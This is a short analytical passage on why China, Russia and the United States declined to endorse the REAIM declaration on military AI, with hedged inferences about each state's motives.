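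China's motives may differ from American ones. Both countries declined to endorse the REAIM declaration, but the Trump administration may have wanted to avoid international commitments in general, while Beijing may have objected to documents that Western allies had drafted. Judging by the public record, Beijing accepts general principles more readily than texts that might restrict its choice of weapons. A desire for freedom of action would explain that pattern, but so would caution about a technology that Chinese leaders don't yet understand well.

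The evidence about Russia is somewhat stronger because Moscow refuses more, including talks in which it would have had a veto. Neither distrust of inspections nor fear of other states' rules explains those refusals well, so Moscow more likely wants to keep its weapons free of any new rule. It is not known whether the General Staff demanded this or the foreign ministry assumed it.
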